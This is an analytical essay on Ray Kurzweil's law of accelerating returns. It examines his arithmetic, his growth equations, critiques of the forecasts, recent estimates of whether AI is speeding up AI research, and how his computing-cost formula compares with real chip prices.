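# Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating technological progress, and why its effects are hard to predict and plan for

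## What Kurzweil predicted

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, holds that technology and other evolutionary processes progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In the law's best-known statement, the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A century of progress at the 2000 rate would therefore take only 25 calendar years, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of such progress. In his books, he also predicts human-level AI by 2029 and, around 2045, a "singularity", his word for a period of change so fast that it breaks with earlier history.

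Kurzweil came to forecasting through engineering. According to the profile *2045* (2011), he built the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people, worked on music synthesizers and speech recognition, and received the National Medal of Technology from President Bill Clinton in 1999. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled seeing most inventions fail in the 1970s because their timing was wrong, so he started to model which components and markets would exist when a product came out. The jacket of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) lists him as a principal researcher at Google, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) introduced him as a futurist and an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company.

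The idea of a coming break in human history is older than Kurzweil's work. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines more intelligent than humans to cause the break.

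### Two views of the future

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor. In exponential growth, the time a quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square, the total is 18 million trillion grains.

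The early internet followed the same pattern. In two years of the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later, the same fourfold growth in two years took it from 20 million to 80 million nodes and changed daily life.

Kurzweil contrasted the "intuitive linear" view of progress with the "historical exponential" view. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people project the pace of the last few years forward and their forecasts fall far short. His usual example is a Nobel laureate who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology, saying it was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current pace, but replied that with the pace doubling every decade, the work would take 25 years.

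Kurzweil's reply is right if the laureate assumed a constant pace of research. If the laureate had already allowed for better instruments and more researchers, Kurzweil's conversion counts the speed-up twice. Kurzweil gives no way to tell which kind of estimate an expert has made.

Kurzweil writes that people also overestimate what the near term will bring, because they leave out necessary details. He attributed the internet share bubble of 1997 to 2000 to investors who had noticed real exponential growth but priced in much faster growth.

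Kurzweil often refers to the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. In 2005 he thought that technology was just beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he put the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. But a pure exponential has no knee, because it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Where it seems to bend depends on the height of the graph's vertical axis. A curve that doubles every decade looks flat and then steep whether the graph stops in 1950 or in 2050, so the impression that the present is the turning point is not evidence for it.

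Kurzweil uses "paradigm" for one technical approach to a task, such as integrated circuits for computing. He expects progress within each paradigm to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then levelling off as the approach nears its limit. He treats Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, as one such curve, and he expected it to end by 2019. The longer trend continues because a new paradigm takes over when the old one reaches its limit. He counted five paradigms in computing, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. The long trend stays exponential only as long as each new paradigm arrives roughly on time.

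### The arithmetic

Kurzweil measures progress in years at the 2000 rate, where one unit is the amount of technological change that occurred in one calendar year around 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, then *t* years after 2000 it is 2^(t/10) units a year, which gives 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Total progress over a period is the sum of the rates during that period. Because the rate rises within each decade, the total depends on how one calculates the sum.

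The headline figures can be reproduced by applying each decade's final rate of progress to the whole decade. The ten years to 2010 then count as 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, and the ten years to 2020 as 10 × 4 = 40. The five years to 2025, at the final rate of their decade, count as 5 × 8 = 40. The total is 100 years of progress in 25 years. Continued to 2100, the sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460, or "on the order of" 20,000.

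The total is smaller if the rate doubles smoothly. After *T* years it is the integral of 2^(t/10), which equals (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), or about 14.43 × (2^(T/10) − 1). This gives 67 years' worth of progress in 25 years and about 14,800 in a century. The first hundred years' worth takes until about 2030.

Kurzweil later gave a version with nearer dates. In the 2005 book, he wrote that the twentieth century's achievements were equivalent to about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, that another 20 years' worth would follow by 2014, and that the next 20 would take only seven years, which means by 2021. He repeated the passage almost word for word in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article in The Futurist. The table compares his figures with the totals under three counting rules, all of which assume that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

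| Period | Each decade at its opening rate | Smooth doubling | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 10 | 14 | 20 | about 25 (2001), about 20 (2005) |
| 2000–2014 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 20 |
| 2014–2021 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 20 |
| 2000–2025 | 50 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 2000–2100 | 10,230 | 14,800 | 20,460 | about 20,000 |

No single rule yields all of his numbers. The figures for 2014 and 2021 are close to what a smooth doubling gives, or to what the rates at the start of each decade give, while the 25-year figure and the total for the century require the rates at the end of each decade. Both sets of figures appear on the same page of the 2005 book. If 40 years' worth of progress had occurred by 2021, reaching 100 years' worth by 2025 would require another 60 in four years, or 15 a year. A rate that doubles every decade would be between 4 and 6 a year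 over that period.

These discrepancies are at most a factor of two, and Kurzweil described his totals as rough. The doubling time matters much more. With smooth doubling every twelve years instead of ten, the century brings about 5,600 years' worth of progress; with doubling every eight years, it brings about 67,000. Kurzweil called his ten-year figure approximate. He also wrote that the acceleration is itself growing, which would shorten the doubling time over the century, but the figure of 20,000 years fits a fixed doubling time of ten years. The ratio between centuries is the same under all three rules. With ten doublings per century, each century brings 2^10 = 1,024 times as much progress as the one before. This matches his statement that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

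Most of the predicted progress also lies far off. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly, the years from 2000 to 2026 contain about 73 years of progress at the 2000 rate, or half of one per cent of the century's total. About half of the total comes after 2090, when each calendar year would bring several hundred years of progress at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil grants that unaided people could not work at such a pace. He expects machine intelligence, or people merged with it, to do the research, so the second half of his curve depends on his forecast for AI.

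This arithmetic does not define a year of progress. Kurzweil equates the overall rate of technical progress with the "paradigm-shift rate", the speed at which one basic approach replaces another. In the 2005 book he plotted the intervals between milestones, which shrink from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He gives no rule for how much progress a milestone contains or for when two milestones count as equal, so an observer could not check whether the years from 2000 to 2014 really held 20 units of progress rather than 12 or 40.

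The unit of progress can also change when others restate Kurzweil's forecast. In *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk by Kurzweil, Brand writes that the next hundred years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years". That is a far smaller claim than 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, everything before 2000 adds up to only about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The world would then have matched the last 20,000 years of history by 2010, and would match all earlier history again in each decade after that. Kurzweil thinks that doublings took longer in the distant past, which raises the total for the past somewhat. But he credits the whole twentieth century with only 20 or 25 years' worth of progress at that rate, so the two claims still differ greatly.

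### Four claims in one

The forecast bundles together four claims that need different evidence. A reader can accept one and reject the next.

Kurzweil's narrowest prediction is that computing will keep improving exponentially. In 2005 he said the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He added that the growth rate was itself rising, a pattern known as double exponential growth, in which doubling times keep shrinking. In his 2024 book he said the price-performance of computing, which is how many calculations per second a fixed sum buys, was doubling about every sixteen months. That is longer than the 2005 figure, although double exponential growth should have made it shorter.

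Kurzweil extended his claim about computing to technology in general. In 2001 he wrote that the law "applies to all of technology", and pointed to DNA sequencing, communications and the shrinking size of devices. He claimed precise measurement only for technologies based on information. In 2024 he defined the law more cautiously, as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. Aircraft and concrete do not obviously fall under that definition.

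Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress rests on the claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. In 2005 he explicitly distinguished this from the yearly doubling in information technology, though readers often confuse the two. Over twenty years, a yearly doubling multiplies a quantity by about a million, while a doubling every decade multiplies it by four. Even a steep fall in computer prices therefore cannot establish how fast technology as a whole is advancing.

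Last, Kurzweil holds that technology's effects on society arrive on a predictable schedule. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. In The Futurist, he wrote that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, and that the effects of nanotechnology would be widespread and obvious by the mid to late 2020s. This claim needs the most evidence, because a trend in what engineers can build has to carry over into what people buy, what regulators allow and how ordinary life then changes. The doubling rate contains no information about any of these.

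### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil first predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine has to converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil has kept the date but changed the name and, to some extent, the content of the milestone. In the 2006 article he predicted "strong AI" for around 2029 and described it as machine thinking that exceeds human thinking. In 2024 he returned to the Turing test, noted that Turing never specified how to run it, and referred to rules he had agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which he called much harder than other interpretations. More recently he has spoken of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A system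 could meet one of these descriptions some years before another, so whether the forecast comes true may depend on which description is used.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity has also shifted. In the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, he defined it as change fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. In the 2024 book, he defined it as the point when people merge with AI by linking their brains to computers in the cloud, expanding their intelligence millions of times over. The term is a metaphor from mathematics and physics, and he has consistently said that no quantity, including the rate of growth, becomes infinite.

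AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, traced the year 2045 largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. The date does not come from the doubling of progress every decade. In that reconstruction, a thousand dollars buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world was already spending more than 10^11 dollars a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote. Even with no growth in spending, a year's purchases would then provide 10^8 × 10^17 = 10^25 calculations per second. Kurzweil's 2006 article estimates about 10^26 for all human brains together. On these numbers, machines match humanity in raw computation during the 2030s, and 2045 allows time for them to pull far ahead. AI Impacts called the lead they would need to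 disrupt society a guess.

Kurzweil has held to both years. "The year 2029 is the consistent date I've predicted", he told an interviewer in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, where he also gave 2045 for the singularity. In 2024 he wrote that "we have kept on schedule". 이 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, that Kurzweil spoke at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026. He granted there that the definition of AGI may be vague but said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still stood by his old forecast.

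His other dates have been less fixed. At the same conference he said that medicine now gives people back about four months of life expectancy for each year they live, and that by 2032 it will give back a full year. In 2016, as 이 noted, he had expected that point to come in 2029.

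## The theory that progress speeds itself up

The law of accelerating returns is based on feedback, in which each generation of tools helps create the next. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expressed this idea as a small mathematical model of computing. A reader can solve the model by hand, and the solution shows which assumption the forecast depends on.

### Kurzweil's model

*V* is the power of computing, measured in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil linked the two with a pair of equations:

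V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, V = c₁W, computing power (V) is proportional to what engineers know (W). In the second, dW/dt = c₂V, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount of knowledge, and V grows exponentially at the same rate.

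If c₁c₂ is 0.069 a year, knowledge doubles every ten years, and so does the amount of new knowledge added each year. Even this simple version is therefore enough to produce the 20,000 years of progress, provided W can stand for technology in general.

Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. The second is harder to defend, because computation is its only source of knowledge, with no contribution from researchers. It describes the 1950s poorly, when people did almost all the work of designing computers, but it becomes more accurate as machines take over more of that work.

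Kurzweil needed something stronger than a simple exponential, because in his data the doubling time of computing had itself shrunk, from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year in the 1990s. He explained this by rising investment. Let spending on computation be N = c₃e^(c₄t), which grows exponentially, and let knowledge grow in proportion to spending times computing power. Then

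dW/dt = c₂NV = k e^(c₄t) W, with k = c₁c₂c₃.

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, k e^(c₄t), which now rises exponentially. Integrating it from time 0 gives

W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential. If k and c₄ are both 0.069, knowledge starts out growing by about 7 per cent a year and spending doubles every decade. Knowledge then grows 2.7-fold in the first decade, 7.4-fold in the second, 55-fold in the third and almost 3,000-fold in the fourth. If spending stayed constant, knowledge would only double each decade.

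Kurzweil's 2001 derivation ends with a different formula, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which he called a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential of time squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year. If the growth rate doubles between year 50 and year 100, it next doubles by year 200, whereas in a double exponential it would double by year 150 and again by year 200.

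Kurzweil solved the equation correctly, apart from a constant factor, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. The slip did not affect his dates either, because he took those from a separate formula that he had fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This one is a true double exponential. It implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, and it gives his date of about 2023 for when a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain. For 2024 it implies a doubling time of eleven months, whereas Kurzweil reported sixteen months that year.

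The correct solution still does not explain the second exponential, because Kurzweil assumed that spending on computing grows exponentially instead of deriving this from the rest of the model. Spending can outgrow the economy only until computing takes up the whole economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the growth rate of knowledge doubles every 23 years instead of every ten.

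### How much each discovery helps the next

A more basic assumption sits in the equation dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where twice the knowledge produces new knowledge exactly twice as fast. Nothing guarantees this. Existing knowledge may help less than that, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, or it may help more. Economists express the possibilities by raising W to a power, usually written as the Greek letter phi:

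dW/dt = kW^φ

If φ is below 1, knowledge grows, but its growth rate keeps falling. If φ equals 1, the growth rate stays constant. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with every advance and W reaches infinity at a definite date. Each case in the table starts at W = 1 with growth of 6.9 per cent a year, the rate that doubles a quantity in a decade.

| Years elapsed | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
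| 10 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 28 | 3.9 | 7 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,024 | infinite in year 29 |

For φ = 0.5 the solution is W = (1 + 0.0347t)², and for φ = 1.5 it is W = 1/(1 − 0.0347t)², which goes to infinity after 28.9 years. The three cases are close together in the first decade, and someone measuring a quantity as vague as technological knowledge could hardly tell them apart.

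The amount of progress in a century depends heavily on φ. In Kurzweil's unit, φ = 1 gives 14,800 years of progress, the same as a smooth doubling every decade, while φ = 0.5 gives about 270. Even small departures from 1 change the result greatly, with a φ of 0.9 giving about 2,800 years and a φ of 1.1 giving 1.9 million. The figure of 20,000 years therefore depends on φ staying almost exactly 1 for a hundred years.

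Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford University, addressed this question with a growth model in 1995. In his model, the speed of discovery is δL^λA^φ, where *A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Jones took φ to be below 1. Growth then fades if the number of researchers stays constant, but can continue indefinitely if it keeps rising. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n* each year, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and *n* = 4 per cent, the stock of ideas grows by 8 per cent a year.

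Jones's model can therefore produce the same smooth exponential as Kurzweil's, but for a different reason. Growth continues because society keeps adding researchers, and it slows when society stops adding them. The same mathematics undercuts Kurzweil's double exponential, which requires φ to be exactly 1. If φ is even slightly below 1, exponentially growing spending produces only an ordinary exponential in the long run.

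Evidence from established industries points to a lower value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier estimates and puts φ well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Kurzweil drew his best example from semiconductors.

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil noted that any power above 1 leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date. He rejected this because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the historical data looked to him like a double exponential. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) compared his singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard for outsiders to see past.

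He proposed that the benefits researchers get from being connected could also produce double exponential growth. If each person gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, the growth equation includes a W × log W term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examined the same form. Growth of this kind is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, so faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a mathematical singularity. Ord thinks the W × log W form is possible but only within a narrow range of conditions, because slight duplication of effort or slightly harder discoveries would push growth out of that range.

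Ord also points out that each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. Equations like Kurzweil's assume that every new piece of knowledge speeds up research immediately. But engineers must design a chip, build it and put it to use before it can help with the next design. If each round takes two years, progress stays finite after any finite number of years, even if a tenfold gain is followed by a hundredfold gain. Growth could become infinite by a given date only if the rounds shrank rapidly towards zero length. Factories and experiments take time, so a model with φ above 1 would stop describing reality well before the date when it predicts infinite growth. It could still be accurate over a large range of improvement before that point.

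### Whether new paradigms keep arriving

Every technical approach eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil (2004) argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that another then replaces it. In his account, as a paradigm matures, pressure for a successor builds and investors fund research into one. By the time the old approach reaches its limit, the new one usually already works in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they went on to replace tubes in computers.

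Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replied in 2001 that technology draws on two less limited resources, its accumulated tools and the variety that inventors and changing markets supply. He accepted that matter and energy limit how much computation is possible, but he did not expect technology to approach those limits in this century.

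A series of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth only if the average doubling time stays the same from one curve to the next. Suppose each paradigm improves computing a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, and lasts twenty years. Performance then doubles every two years on average. If the next paradigm takes forty years to deliver the same gain, the average doubling time becomes four years. If it takes twenty years but brings only a hundredfold gain, the doubling time becomes about three years. For growth to accelerate, as Kurzweil claims, later paradigms must bring larger gains or take less time than earlier ones. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe his picture as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than the last.

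The historical record behind this picture is short. Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing, which means four replacements. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, the chance of a fifth successful replacement is five in six, but the chance that the next four all succeed is only five in nine. The rule treats replacements as comparable trials, which is doubtful, but it shows roughly how little four cases can establish.

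Kurzweil's main example also has a selection problem, because he chose computing for its unbroken series of new technologies replacing old ones. Passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets, but airliners today cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s. Supersonic airliners entered service but were later withdrawn. Money and demand give engineers a reason to look for a new approach, but they don't guarantee that one is physically possible at an acceptable price.

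Kurzweil's forecast of what would replace flat chips partly tests his theory. In 2001 he called it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would take over when flat chips reached their limit in the 2010s, and he listed carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the candidates. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and package several chips together, which fits the general direction of his forecast. But no alternative has replaced silicon in general computing.

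Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made his own forecast conditional on technological trends continuing. Bostrom thought they probably would continue but did not claim to know it. The evidence from past paradigms supports his weaker position better than it supports a law of accelerating progress.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, criticized the theory in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware running today's programs would not produce human-level intelligence, so accelerating returns would have to apply to software as well. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument step by step. The required software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying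 brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered none of these likely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". The closer researchers looked, the more variation between neurons they found. In terms of the growth equation, Allen and Greaves claimed that φ is low in brain science, because each discovery exposes further problems. More computing power would help neuroscientists, but the problems would grow as well.

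In *Kurzweil responds*, published in the same magazine, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. His main counter-argument was that the human genome holds too little information to specify a separate design for each of the brain's trillions of connections. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of design information after compression, and that roughly half of it concerns the brain. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and scientists need to understand those patterns.

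The estimate shows that the initial design of the brain is compact, but not that scientists can work it out quickly, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that takes decades to understand. The genome also works only inside a developing body, whose chemistry turns the instructions into tissue.

Events since 2011 fit neither side well. Kurzweil had described copying the design of the brain as the most compelling route to intelligent software. Developers built today's leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. This is closest to building from scratch, so a brake on neuroscience did not stop AI. The brake may still slow neuroscience itself, and Kurzweil's forecasts for medicine and for linking brains to computers depend on that field.

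### A ceiling for technology as a whole

Kurzweil holds that each single paradigm follows an S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) that the overall course of evolution and technology follows one too. He placed its midpoint close to the present, which would mean that the pace of change is near its peak and will decline.

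The standard equation for an S-curve is the logistic equation:

dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K)

*K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate when *W* is far below it. At that stage, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Yearly progress peaks when *W* reaches half of *K*, then falls towards zero.

The ceiling is very hard to estimate from the early part of such a curve. Suppose a quantity starts at one thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every decade. After 60 years it has grown about 60-fold, whereas a pure exponential would have grown 64-fold. That 6 per cent difference would be too small to detect in any historical measure of technology. After 100 years the logistic quantity has grown about 500-fold and the exponential one 1,024-fold. After 130 years the figures are about 890 and 8,192.

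Modis's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a close exponential fit as proof that growth will continue. It does not establish his date for the peak, because a fit that cannot rule out a ceiling usually cannot locate one either. He derived the date from a list of historical milestones, and a different list would give a different date. Kurzweil accepts that there is some ultimate limit, but he and Modis disagree about how far away it is, and neither the logistic nor the exponential equation can settle that.

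### Is AI now speeding up AI research?

Kurzweil's model becomes more realistic as machines do more of the research, and since about 2025 AI systems have been doing a growing share of it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes several feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or work with robots to produce more chips. Kurzweil's equations most closely describe the chip design loop. Most of the recent evidence concerns software, where improvements do not have to wait for a new factory.

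Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure whether the software loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

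They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and computing power, have each roughly tripled every year. On those figures, effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace constant. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity without outside help, which works out at about 15 per cent more productivity per point.

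The group roughly estimates the actual gain at 9 per cent a point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by about half. More staff and computing power have supplied the rest, as in Jones's model. The group concluded that AI is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

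The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports vary widely. The paper cites a survey by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a gain of about 4 times for its own staff using a recent model. Neither figure measures how fast research advances as a whole.

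The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure were right and research effort had only tripled, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The result is a first estimate, and could fall on either side of the threshold.

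Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training an AI system requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computation to zero halves the total, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Shortages of data, of computing power for experiments or of human judgement could end a spurt in the same way. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming equally better at other work in the economy, and the acceleration would then do little for technology in general.

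Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and writer, found little sign of an intelligence explosion in the public data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Naam has long argued that the difficulty of building a system rises faster than its intelligence. He once calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

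That calculation leaves out the work that the team's new system could do. If a team with intelligence 1 could build a system with intelligence 2, the same square rule would let that system build one with intelligence of about 2.8. The next would reach about 3.4, and later ones would approach 4 without passing it. Progress still levels off, but only after several rounds of improvement, and this result depends on a square rule that nobody has measured.

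Two of the economists behind the feedback model consider the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain link (METR, 2026). They found none of the proposed bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data could narrow the uncertainty, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for their own research, a quantity they need for their model.

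## Measured trends in single technologies

Kurzweil gathered more data on computing than on any other technology, and his most exact forecast was about computing. For the 2001 essay, he plotted the instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upwards instead, because the doubling time had shrunk over the century.

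### The computing formula and real chips

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to these machines, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. The formula gives 10^−5 for 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours, and about one per second for 1950. It gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for 2000, about 10^16 for 2023 and about 10^17 for 2026.

Checking the later values requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI systems, at 32 bits, or about seven decimal digits. Newer GPUs also offer shorter formats, which AI developers prefer for their speed. To compare chips across formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by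 the number of bits per operation. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought on average about 1.4 × 10^12 of these bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 1.8 × 10^14 calculations per second at 8 bits.

The table compares this average and two individual chips with the formula's value for the start of 2026, 1.1 × 10^17. The table assumes that a chip runs twice as fast each time the number of bits halves.

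| Hardware | Price used | 16-bit calculations per second per $1,000 | 8-bit calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 in 2025 | 4 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 | about 1,400-fold |
| Average of AI chips sold in late 2025 | estimated purchase prices | 9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | about 600-fold |
| Google TPU v6e | Google's own cost | 2.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | about 240-fold |

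Kurzweil's formula passed 1.8 × 10^14 in 2017, so the average AI chip was eight or nine years behind it. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI uses peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and leaves out the cost of the server around the chip, while Kurzweil priced whole machines. Those differences make the gap look smaller, but Nvidia's high margin makes it look larger, as does inflation, because $1,000 in 2000 had almost twice the buying power it has now. None of these corrections approaches a factor of several hundred.

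Part of the gap may come from Kurzweil's assumption that neural network calculations would cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones, particularly on partly analogue circuits. He wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards counted neural network calculations. But he fitted the formula to conventional machines, and it reproduces his published dates, such as a human brain's worth of computing for $1,000 in about 2023, without an extra factor of 100. If he was relying on the hundredfold saving to reach 10^17, conventional chips needed to reach only 10^15 by 2026, and the average chip missed that by a factor of about six. Developers have made neural networks cheaper by using fewer bits, but analogue circuits have not replaced digital ones.

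Kurzweil later moved his forecast to an earlier date. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second by 2019, even with conventional silicon. His own formula gives only 5 × 10^14 for that year. In 2025, the average AI chip still fell short of his 2019 forecast by a factor of more than fifty, measured at 8-bit precision.

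### Did doubling times keep shrinking?

The formula overestimated the progress of real chips because it is based on doubling times that keep shrinking. In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil put the doubling time at 11 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that 32-bit calculations per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That is about a 70-fold gain over fifteen years, while Kurzweil's formula implies a 26,000-fold gain over the same years.

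The doubling time varies somewhat with the chips counted. It was about 2.1 years for GPUs popular in machine learning and almost three years for those offering the most computing per dollar in each month. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible on this evidence.

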